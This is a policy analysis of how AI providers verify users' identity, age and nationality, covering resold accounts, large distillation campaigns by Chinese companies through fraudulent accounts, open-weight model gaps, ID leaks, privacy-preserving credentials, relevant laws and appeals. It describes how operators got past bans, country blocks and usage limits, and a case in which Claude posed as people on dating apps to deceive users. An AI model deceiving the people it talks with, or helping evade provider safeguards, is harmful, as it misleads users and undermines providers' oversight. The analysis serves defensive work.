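### Accounts that change hands

A verified account can be stolen, lent or sold. A victim of theft will usually complain and help the provider recover the account. Someone who lends or sells an account will instead help the new user, if necessary by handing over the physical security key that OpenAI requires for its cybersecurity programme.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells people in China access to American models. When forged documents fail, its agents recruit people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person. Because the document is genuine and the face matches it, a stricter version of the same check would not detect a problem. The access rule is broken only later, when someone else starts using the account.

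A provider therefore has to watch how people use an account after verification. The US agencies suggest comparing an account's usage with the price of its subscription and looking for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately. They say Chinese AI companies have bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which would produce both patterns. Long hours of use are weaker evidence of account sharing than they used to be, because one programmer can leave an AI agent working all night.

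None of this would reveal a child who borrows a parent's account for half an hour. A provider might notice a sudden change in topics and writing style if it still looks for signs of age after verifying the account's owner, but OpenAI stops looking after verification.

Thieves also steal API keys, the long passwords that let a developer's software use a model. Anthropic reports that resellers have used keys belonging to legitimate companies. The requests then appear to come from a business the provider may have vetted thoroughly, and the first sign of misuse may be a jump in that customer's bill. Spending limits and alerts help because the customer also wants to stop the misuse.

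### Facts that change after the check

The right time to repeat a check depends on who learns of a change first. A provider can put some changes in a calendar, such as an 18th birthday or the end of an approved research project, and governments publish changes to their sanctions lists. Changes that only the user or their employer knows about, such as a new job, a move abroad or the sale of a company, are the hardest to catch. If a sanctioned shareholder raises its stake in a customer from 45% to 50%, US companies must stop serving that customer, even though its name, address and staff have not changed.

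For changes like these, a provider can recheck everyone at regular intervals. If a share *λ* of approved users become ineligible each year, and the provider rechecks each of them every *T* years, the share whose approval is out of date at any time is roughly

*λT* / 2.

Suppose a biology programme has 20,000 approved scientists and 12% of them leave their institutions each year. With annual checks, about 1,200 people at any given time would have access they no longer qualify for. Quarterly checks would reduce this to about 300, but the provider would have to do four times as many checks.

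Requiring scientists to sign in through their employer's account system would be cheaper. A departing scientist would then lose access when the employer closes their work account, often on the scientist's last day. This depends on the employer closing the account promptly, and it doesn't help if a scientist stays in the same job but moves to a project the provider never approved.

Changes can also make a blocked user eligible. If a foreign researcher becomes a US permanent resident, the provider will still exclude them based on its old records. The provider won't notice this error, because a newly eligible user looks the same as any other blocked user. The provider needs to let users submit new evidence and tell them that they can.

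### Fraudulent accounts and distillation

The best public evidence on fraudulent accounts comes from disputes over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

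They reached Claude through resellers with accounts spread across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that sell access to the model. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to it.

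By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the original three.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
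| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | – | No figure; it bought transcripts from other companies |

These figures don't measure growth precisely, because the periods differ and Anthropic has probably become better at finding such accounts. They also exclude any campaigns it missed. But the practice continued after the February disclosure and the accompanying bans.

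The accusations come from a competitor, and outsiders cannot check how Anthropic traced the accounts. The advisory from the US agencies names five of the seven companies and adds another, StepFun. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who calls the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology. Tian also points out that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic agrees, but its complaint is about the false accounts and the breach of its terms, which Tian's point does not address.

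#### What this shows about country blocks

Anthropic's block on China failed on a large scale because it depends on where a connection appears to come from. Most of the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used to forward its customers' requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic offers Claude.

Uren reports that some users in China get around the block and pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, whereas an effective block would at least make access more expensive. Resellers can charge so little partly because they exploit free credits, split subscriptions among several customers and sell records of their customers' conversations to AI companies. Some also charge for a leading model but supply a cheaper one. The resellers' customers include professors, students and hobbyists, so demand would remain even if every AI company stopped distilling.

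Some Chinese companies can use American AI services openly through foreign subsidiaries. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that cites the *Financial Times*, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms it links to the Chinese military. OpenAI said it bans access from inside China but lets some companies with Chinese owners use its services from permitted countries. A country block that worked as designed would therefore let these subsidiaries through. Only a rule about ownership, like Anthropic's, would exclude them, and a shell company might not obey it even if an honest subsidiary would.

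Admitting only approved customers seems to work much better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the public. It could have missed some, but a few hundred vetted organisations are far easier to watch than millions of accounts.

Country blocks still keep out people who won't go to much trouble to get around them, and they give the provider clear grounds for closing an account. They also force large users to spread their requests over thousands of accounts, which leaves patterns that a provider can detect.

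### Controls that work without identity

Content classifiers check the request and the reply, so they work the same way on a stolen account as on a legitimate one. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract Fable 5's hacking abilities and gave up because the model's cybersecurity safeguards made the results too poor. The safeguards protected Fable 5 without identifying anyone, but they also led Zhipu's employees to switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

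A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can miss harm that depends on the wider context. In another case from the September report, Claude posed as a person behind about three-quarters of the profiles on a group of dating apps, sending roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed that the operator was deceiving its users to sell them more messages.

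Per-account usage limits can make large-scale copying slower and more expensive, but an operator with enough accounts can stay below almost any limit. The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account in total. Moonshot's forwarded requests averaged fewer than six per account per day, which is fewer than many people send in a morning. Alibaba's use was heavier, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account.

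To stop such campaigns, a provider has to link related accounts and treat them as one user. It can look for accounts that share a payment card, a device or an unusual pattern of timing, then apply a single usage limit to the group or ban every account in it. DeepSeek's accounts, for instance, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. A shared network address is much weaker evidence, because thousands of students may use the same university connection. A provider should therefore require several shared unusual features before it punishes anyone, and check whether the accounts simply belong to the same company or class.

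A provider can link accounts only if it keeps some data. One request to analyse a spreadsheet looks harmless, and a campaign becomes visible only when thousands of similar requests arrive from different accounts. If the provider recognises the pattern on day 20 but has deleted everything older than a day, it cannot tell which other accounts took part. It may not need to keep every conversation, since times, payment details and a short summary of each prompt's structure might be enough to connect the accounts, though not to show what they were doing.

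A provider can also make the replies less useful for copying. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which would be better training material. Because this applies to everyone, the provider doesn't have to judge who is honest. The US agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers. That might spoil a rival's training data, but a wrongly suspected researcher would get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic gave up a similar practice in June, when it agreed to make its limits on AI development visible.

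These methods are often most useful for deciding whom to verify. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban anyone who doesn't provide it. This will not stop everyone, since the grey market also sells accounts that have already passed an identity check.

#### What the text of a request cannot reveal

No classifier can read nationality from a question. A US citizen and a Canadian who want to know why their code never stops running will ask in much the same words. In terms of probability, evidence changes the odds that a user is a foreign person according to

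odds after = odds before × P(request | foreign person) / P(request | not a foreign person).

For nearly every request, the two probabilities are almost equal, so the odds hardly change. A question in Spanish might raise the odds a little, but tens of millions of people in the United States speak Spanish, and most of them are citizens. A classifier that relied on language would mainly discriminate against them.

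The same is true of sanctions, because a sanctioned company's request for a cover letter looks like anyone else's and does not show who owns the company. Requests reveal more about age, since users sometimes mention things like being in tenth grade, which is why OpenAI can predict it at all. Controls that do not rely on identity work best for biology and cybersecurity, where the rules are largely about the content of the request. For nationality and sanctions, a provider can use these controls to find suspicious accounts but not to determine who is eligible.

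### Models without accounts

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and change it, including by removing its safeguards. The developer has no accounts to verify, no record of requests to examine and no way to withdraw access, and sees at most that somebody downloaded a file. It therefore cannot enforce any rule that depends on who the user is.

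The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through an account with a hosting company, which can check its customers. But a user who dislikes one host's rules can choose another in a different country, or rent the hardware directly. Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

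Governments could instead require developers to verify everyone who downloads a model. According to an essay in Just Security, a website on law and security, this would destroy what makes open models valuable and do little about domestic misuse. The requirement would also be hard to enforce, because one verified person could pass the file on to others.

#### Whether gates only move people elsewhere

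Open-weight models provide a strong argument against capability gates. A determined user who fails a check can download an open model instead, and if that model is good enough, the gate has only inconvenienced honest people. Another Just Security essay applies similar reasoning to national policy, arguing that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when developers around the world are improving and sharing open models.

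Defenders of access controls can accept that open models catch up and still argue that the delay is useful, because it gives software companies time to fix vulnerabilities and governments time to prepare. The best closed models also keep improving, so anyone who has to rely on open ones stays behind. Running a large model privately takes money and skill, which may deter less committed people.

The strength of this reply depends mainly on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which researchers measure in several ways. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and looks for the date when a public closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI does something similar with its own index and lists its estimates since early 2025 in *Open-weight models*. Two other estimates cover only hacking ability: Barry's, in *Open-weight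 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, and broadly the same in December |
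| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for the best open model, 177 for the best American one |

Open models are therefore roughly three to seven months behind. The true gap may be larger than the general indexes suggest, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Raschka also notes that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

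Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its trusted partners. AISI found that the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks. Anyone excluded from Mythos 5 therefore had to wait nearly five months for comparable hacking ability, at least as measured by those tests.

Five months is a long time if defenders use it, since companies can often fix a known flaw in days or weeks. But open models are already dangerous where fixes are slow to arrive. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open model from Z.ai, could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Limiting access to a stronger closed model does not prevent these attacks.

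A five-month gap is much less useful in biology, because developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes longer. None of the estimates in the table measures the ability to make a biological weapon, so the gap for that ability could be quite different. Access controls on biology might still keep a novice away from the most helpful model for a while, but governments should not count on having enough time to build a defence.

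The gap also depends partly on how well access controls work. According to the US agencies, Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1. If they are right, fraudulent accounts on a closed model helped produce an open one that anyone can use without an account. Better detection of distillation could then make everyone who relies on open models wait longer, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much longer.

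The argument about displacement makes no legal difference for sanctions, because a US provider may not serve a sanctioned company even if a free alternative is just as good. Teenagers who fail an age check are more likely to try a chatbot with weaker checks than to download a model, so the argument's relevance to them depends on how regulators treat smaller services. The argument matters most for the limits that companies choose to set on biology and cybersecurity. A provider can test each new open model for the capabilities the provider withholds, and relax a limit once people can easily get the same help elsewhere.

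## Limiting the harm that verification does to users

Most people who have to pass identity and age checks have done nothing wrong. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about a possible pregnancy, or about leaving a violent husband, may decide not to ask if they have to show a passport first. Others have no passport, and when someone does show one, the service may keep a copy that a thief can steal.

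### Privacy, leaks and missing papers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, objects to the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors, partly because age checks could link every chatbot conversation to a verified identity. EFF argues that the bill would cut off dissidents, trans people, undocumented people and survivors of abuse from AI tools, because they often avoid services that require identification.

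A facial age estimate doesn't require a name, so EFF overstates the technical point when it writes, "To verify your age, a system must determine and record who you are." But users have to take a company's word that it deletes the selfie. EFF (2026) argued, in writing about the chat platform Discord, that people speak differently when they merely fear that someone could trace their words to an ID. It did not estimate how many would hold back. The effect is probably small for a subscriber who already pays with a card in their own name, and largest for someone with a free account under a nickname.

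Verification can expose users' IDs to leaks. In October 2025, Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) disclosed that an intruder had broken into the systems of 5CA, a customer support contractor, and might have seen about 70,000 users' ID photos. The contractor had used the photos to review age appeals, so the people affected may include users who sent an ID because they thought Discord had their age wrong.

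A much larger theft came to light in September 2026. IDScan, a Louisiana company, checks IDs for businesses such as car rental firms and entertainment venues, and stores the scans in its cloud. The company's preliminary estimate is that the theft affected 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). It has not explained how it reached that estimate. The sellers claimed to have 153 million driver's license scans (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*).

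The intruders had access to IDScan's systems for at least 154 days, and quick deletion protects people less the longer intruders stay. If a verification firm checks 10,000 new people a day and keeps each document for *D* days, intruders who stay for *L* days can copy the documents of about 10,000 × (*D* + *L*) people.

| How long the firm keeps documents | People exposed by a one-day breach | People exposed by a 154-day breach |
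|---|---|---|
| It deletes them at once | 10,000 | 1.54 million |
| 7 days | 80,000 | 1.61 million |
| 1 year | 3.66 million | 5.19 million |

Quick deletion works very well against a brief theft but less well against intruders who stay for months, because they can copy each document as it arrives. The firm can avoid this problem by analysing the face or document on the user's own phone, so that it never receives the image. Discord now requires this of the firms that estimate its users' ages from their faces.

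Checks also exclude people who have no documents. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that over 800 million people lack official proof of identity. More than half are children with unregistered births. About 41% of adults without ID say they cannot buy a SIM card, which would also exclude them from checks that need a phone.

In the United States, estimates of how many people lack ID depend heavily on which document a check requires. The Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement's *Who Couldn't Verify Their Citizenship and Identity*, based on surveys by the University of Maryland group, estimates that 2.6 million adult citizens have no government photo ID. A larger number, 34.5 million, have no driving licence or state ID that shows their current name and address. Having current details on an ID matters for voting, but Anthropic's identity check does not list a current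 address among its requirements, so the smaller figure is a better guide to how many people it excludes.

A nationality check would exclude many more. The same group estimates that 21.3 million adult citizens have no proof of citizenship or could not get it by the next day. If Anthropic had responded to the June order by asking every American for such proof, these eligible citizens would have lost access, at least temporarily.

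#### When checks exclude fewer people

Defenders of verification can reply that without it, providers often have to block everyone. Anthropic had no nationality check, so it shut out all its users in June, and unvetted biologists cannot use Fable 5 for professional biology. In a letter to two senators, EFF (2026) proposed giving all users the same privacy protections so that companies don't need to know anyone's age. This would work well for privacy settings, but a provider that treats all requests for a working exploit alike has to either refuse security professionals or help criminals.

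A provider can also limit checks to the few capabilities that need them, so that people can ask about their health or politics without being verified. This seems to me the strongest safeguard where a company sets its own limits, though it does not help when a law requires a check on every user.

Even a check limited to a small share of users can affect many people. Discord said over 90% of its users would never have to verify their age, according to PC Gamer's *Discord delays its global age verification after upsetting almost everyone on Earth*. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the rest could be as many as 20 million people.

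### Who holds the data in Anthropic's two checks

Anthropic uses different firms to check identity and age, and the two arrangements leave very different records behind.

| | Identity check | Age check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Persona | Yoti |
| What the user provides | A physical photo ID and sometimes a selfie | A selfie, an ID or proof from Yoti's app |
| Who keeps the images | Persona | Nobody; Yoti deletes them after the check |
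| What Anthropic can see | The verification records, through Persona's platform | A pass or a fail |
| What a reviewer could examine later | The document and any selfie | Only the result |

Anthropic is the "data controller" for the identity check, which means it decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona keeps it. Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems, and says it does not train models on them. It gives no retention period on its help page, but says there that it may have to share the data in response to a valid legal process, so a court might be able to connect a verified name with an account and its conversations.

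Yoti's approach is much safer for the user, because a thief or court can't later get a document that Yoti no longer has. But nobody can re-examine a mistaken result, so a user who fails has to submit new evidence. For identity checks, a provider could keep most of this safety and still re-examine disputed results by deleting the images as soon as the appeal period ends.

In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files openly accessible online. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the files described 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the files contained only code that already runs on users' devices, and that customers choose which checks to use. The article does not describe any leak of ID documents, but it shows that a verification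 firm can check much more than identity. Anthropic's help page does not list which of Persona's checks Anthropic has turned on.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

A digital credential can let someone prove that they are over 18, or live in a particular country, without showing the rest of their ID. Three parties take part. The issuer, such as a national ID office, vouches for the facts. The holder keeps the credential in a wallet app, and the verifier, here an AI provider, asks for proof. *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) describes the version the EU is planning, which treats each attribute separately. In simplified form, it works like this:

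1. The issuer checks the person once and lists attributes such as name, birth date, country of residence and "over 18".
2. For each attribute *a*, the issuer picks a random number *s* and computes a hash, *H*(*s*, *a*), a short code that reveals neither input. It signs the list of hashes and sends everything to the person's phone.
3. The AI provider asks whether the user is over 18 and sends a random challenge.
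4. If the user agrees, the wallet sends the signed list of hashes, the "over 18" attribute and that attribute's random number. It also signs the challenge with a secret key tied to the credential.
5. The provider recomputes the hash, finds it on the list, and checks both signatures.

With this method, called selective disclosure, the provider sees that a trusted issuer has confirmed "over 18", but sees only hashes of the name and birth date. Without the random numbers, a provider could hash every possible birth date and see which one matched, because a century contains only about 36,500 dates. The wallet does not have to contact the issuer during the check, so the issuer need not learn which chatbot the person uses.

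The signed list looks the same every time, so two companies could compare their copies and discover that they have the same customer. A wallet can reduce this risk by holding a batch of credentials and using each one once, but the issuer could still recognise the credentials if it worked with a verifier.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by not sending the credential at all. The wallet instead produces a mathematical proof that it holds some credential *c* and signature *σ* for which

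Verify(issuer's public key, *c*, *σ*) = true, and birth date in *c* ≤ today − 18 years.

The provider can check that the statement is true but learns neither *c* nor *σ*. Each proof contains fresh randomness, so two proofs from the same person do not match. The same method could show that a user lives in one of the countries a provider supports without revealing which one, though the proof would also have to hide which country's issuer signed the credential.

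A verifier needs to know that the issuer has not revoked a credential, but looking up the credential's entry on a public list can reveal which credential it is. *ShadowPath* (2026) proposes that the user's wallet look up the entry and prove the result without revealing the entry's position on the list.

These methods hide the user's name only during the check. If the user signs in with a work email address and pays by card, the provider still knows who they are.

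### Europe's age app and identity wallet

The EU is trying to make such proofs widely available through an age verification app and a broader digital identity wallet. On April 15, the European Commission's president announced that the app was "technically ready" (Duball, *European Commission's age verification app 'technically ready,' rollout to come*). Two weeks later, the Commission urged member states to release it quickly, either as a separate app or as part of their wallets (European Commission, 2026). The Commission also plans to set criteria for the organisations that issue proofs of age.

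A user can create a proof by scanning a passport and taking a video selfie, and the app compares the two on the phone. Biometric Update reports that people can also use an EU identity card, a banking app that has their birth date, or a service counter. The counter could help those who cannot manage the scan. In April, zero-knowledge proofs were ready to activate on Android but not on iPhones, whose users would receive single-use proofs for the time being.

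The wallet is behind schedule. By law, every member state should offer one by December 24, 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three countries had done so. In early December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The Commission was still working on certification requirements.

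The design usefully limits what companies can ask for. A company must register to request data from a wallet, and the wallet is meant to reject requests that go beyond the registration. A chatbot provider registered to ask only for "over 18" could not also ask for a name. However, there is currently no plan to let a website explain in the wallet why it wants the data. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups also warn that the safeguards are not ready and that the system could make people easier to track.

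Even if the wallet launched on time, an AI provider could not rely on it alone, because it is optional and only for Europeans. Anthropic would also have to drop its rule against digital IDs to accept it.

### Personhood credentials

Some abuse depends on one operator having thousands of accounts, like the distillation network that ran more than 20,000 at once. To stop this, a provider needs to know only that each account belongs to a different person. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a credential for this purpose. The group included researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities.

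An issuer gives each person at most one credential, for example one for each holder of a tax number. The holder can then prove to a service that they have a valid credential without showing it. Each service sees a different pseudonym for that person, which stays the same whenever they return. The service can therefore limit each person to one account, or keep out someone it has banned, without learning their name. Even if the services and the issuer pooled their records, they could not connect the pseudonyms.

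The limit applies per issuer, so if a provider accepts credentials from five issuers, one person could open five accounts. An operator who wants 20,000 accounts would have to recruit at least 4,000 people. That is far harder than renting 20,000 phone numbers, but a grey market that already recruits people to pass identity checks might supply some of them.

The proposal has not led to a working system on this scale. Porcelli (2026) classes it in *Clear Human Web* as a concept that has not been deployed. World, a private company that scans people's irises to check that each is a unique human, says it has verified about 18 million people. But many people will not want to give a company a biometric record in order to use a chatbot. Another project, Idena, held live tests to confirm that its members were human, and some members then rented out their keys.

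Porcelli would build on the EU wallet instead. A person would show their state credential to one registered issuer and receive a limited number of anonymous tokens, which the issuer would sign without seeing their contents. The person's browser would spend a token at each website, and the website would learn only that a person vouches for the visitor. The proposal still depends on the delayed wallets, and capping tokens per person would need a wallet feature that does not yet exist.

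### What private proofs cannot do

A credential cannot show what someone intends to do. A virologist could prove their profession anonymously, but the provider would still have to judge the project, which would be harder if it couldn't call the virologist's institute and ask about them.

A credential also cannot stop an adult from unlocking the wallet, proving that they are over 18 and handing the phone to a child. Strong privacy makes organised lending harder to detect, because a provider that receives untraceable age proofs cannot tell whether one adult has vouched for three accounts or 3,000. Giving each holder one pseudonym per service would expose lending on that larger scale, but it would also let the service recognise a returning user. Adler and colleagues would also make holders confirm periodically that the credential is still theirs, which limits how long a buyer can use it.

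Sanctions screening is the check least suited to private proofs. A wallet could in theory prove that its holder's name is not on a sanctions list, but name matching is too inexact to work without a human reviewer. A US company would also struggle to freeze and report a listed customer's credit without knowing who the customer is. Private proofs suit age limits, country limits and caps on the number of accounts. Where the law requires a name, a provider can only collect as little else as possible and restrict who sees the data.

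### Laws that limit checks

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose. A provider that needs to know only whether someone is 18 would struggle to justify keeping a passport scan. But other laws, such as OFAC's rules, require companies to keep records, in OFAC's case for ten years for each transaction the rules cover. The provider can often satisfy both requirements by recording the result of the check and deleting the image.

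Selfies come under stricter rules. The GDPR generally requires explicit consent before a company uses biometric data to identify someone. That consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if the only alternative is losing the account. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 or more if a company fails to do so. It is less clear how these laws treat software that estimates age without identifying anyone.

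Children's privacy law creates a dilemma because a company may have to collect a child's data to find out that the user is a child. In February 2026, the Federal Trade Commission responded by declining to enforce COPPA against companies for collecting data to verify ages (EPIC, *FTC declines to enforce a kids privacy law*, 2026). EFF's David Greene objected that such data poses the same threats COPPA is meant to address.

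#### Discrimination by nationality

A company that checks nationality more strictly than the law requires may be breaking the law. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the US Justice Department concluded that the company's export checks had required newly hired permanent residents to show a foreign passport, even though export rules do not treat them as foreign persons. That case was about employees, but some US courts have let non-citizens sue businesses that refused them contracts because of their immigration status.

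British equality law covers services and treats nationality as part of race, so a provider that applied a US order to customers in London could not assume the order would be a defence there. The safest course is to ask whether users are eligible rather than where they come from, and to accept every document that proves eligibility. A provider should never demand more proof because a user has a foreign name or uses a foreign language.

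#### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech limits the age checks a government can impose, but not those a private company chooses to do.

The leading case is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Texas required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6 to 3 in June 2025. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental, so the law had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, because adults have a right to see the material and the law made them identify themselves first.

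The ruling gives states strong support for age checks on a chatbot that produces pornography, but much less for checks on a general assistant, because children have a right to read most of what it writes. Later rulings have been mixed. In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a challenge continued, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. That December, a federal judge temporarily blocked a Texas law that required app stores to verify every user's age.

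In an August 2026 letter, EFF reports that federal courts have largely blocked state laws on "age-appropriate design", which restrict how online services may present themselves to children. EFF campaigns against such laws, and not all of the rulings concern age checks. But together with the Texas decision, the rulings suggest that *Paxton* has not settled whether a state could require proof of age for ordinary conversation with an AI.

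### When an eligible user fails

Some eligible people will fail even the most carefully designed checks. EFF complained that the original GUARD Act contained no way to appeal an error in age estimation. Anthropic does better by letting users who run out of attempts at the identity check contact it through a form, and by letting users appeal account bans. But its help page gives no deadline for a decision, so a user who has heard nothing for a week can't tell whether anyone is still reviewing the case.

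In a fair procedure, the provider first notifies the user which fact it could not establish and what evidence would settle it. For example, the user needs to know whether to send a new photograph because the document was unreadable, or a different document because the first did not show permanent residence. The provider should also tell the user what they can still do in the meantime and how to download past conversations. It need not reveal the signals it uses to detect fraud.

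An eligible user who fails a check needs a second method that uses different evidence. An adult who looks young will probably fail another selfie check but may pass with a driving licence. A person without papers might have a reference whom the provider can verify. The second method should be about as hard to cheat as the first, since ineligible users will try it too.

A second verification method also makes human review practical by reducing the number of cases. Suppose 10,000 eligible users fail a check, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes per case. Reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours. If 90% of those users then passed by the second method, reviewing the rest would take 250 hours.

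The reviewer must be able to overturn the result and should see the original evidence if it still exists. If a purely automated decision seriously affects someone, the GDPR often gives them a right to human review. After the Discord breach, no provider should let users send passports through an ordinary support ticket. Reviewers should open documents inside the verification system, and the provider should delete them once the case closes.

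The provider should also set itself a deadline, perhaps seven days, and say what happens if it misses that deadline. The GDPR normally allows a month to respond to such a request, which is a long time for a student to be without their notes. For an age check, the provider could give the user a restricted version until someone decides the case. It can't do that for a possible sanctions match, so it should review those cases first.
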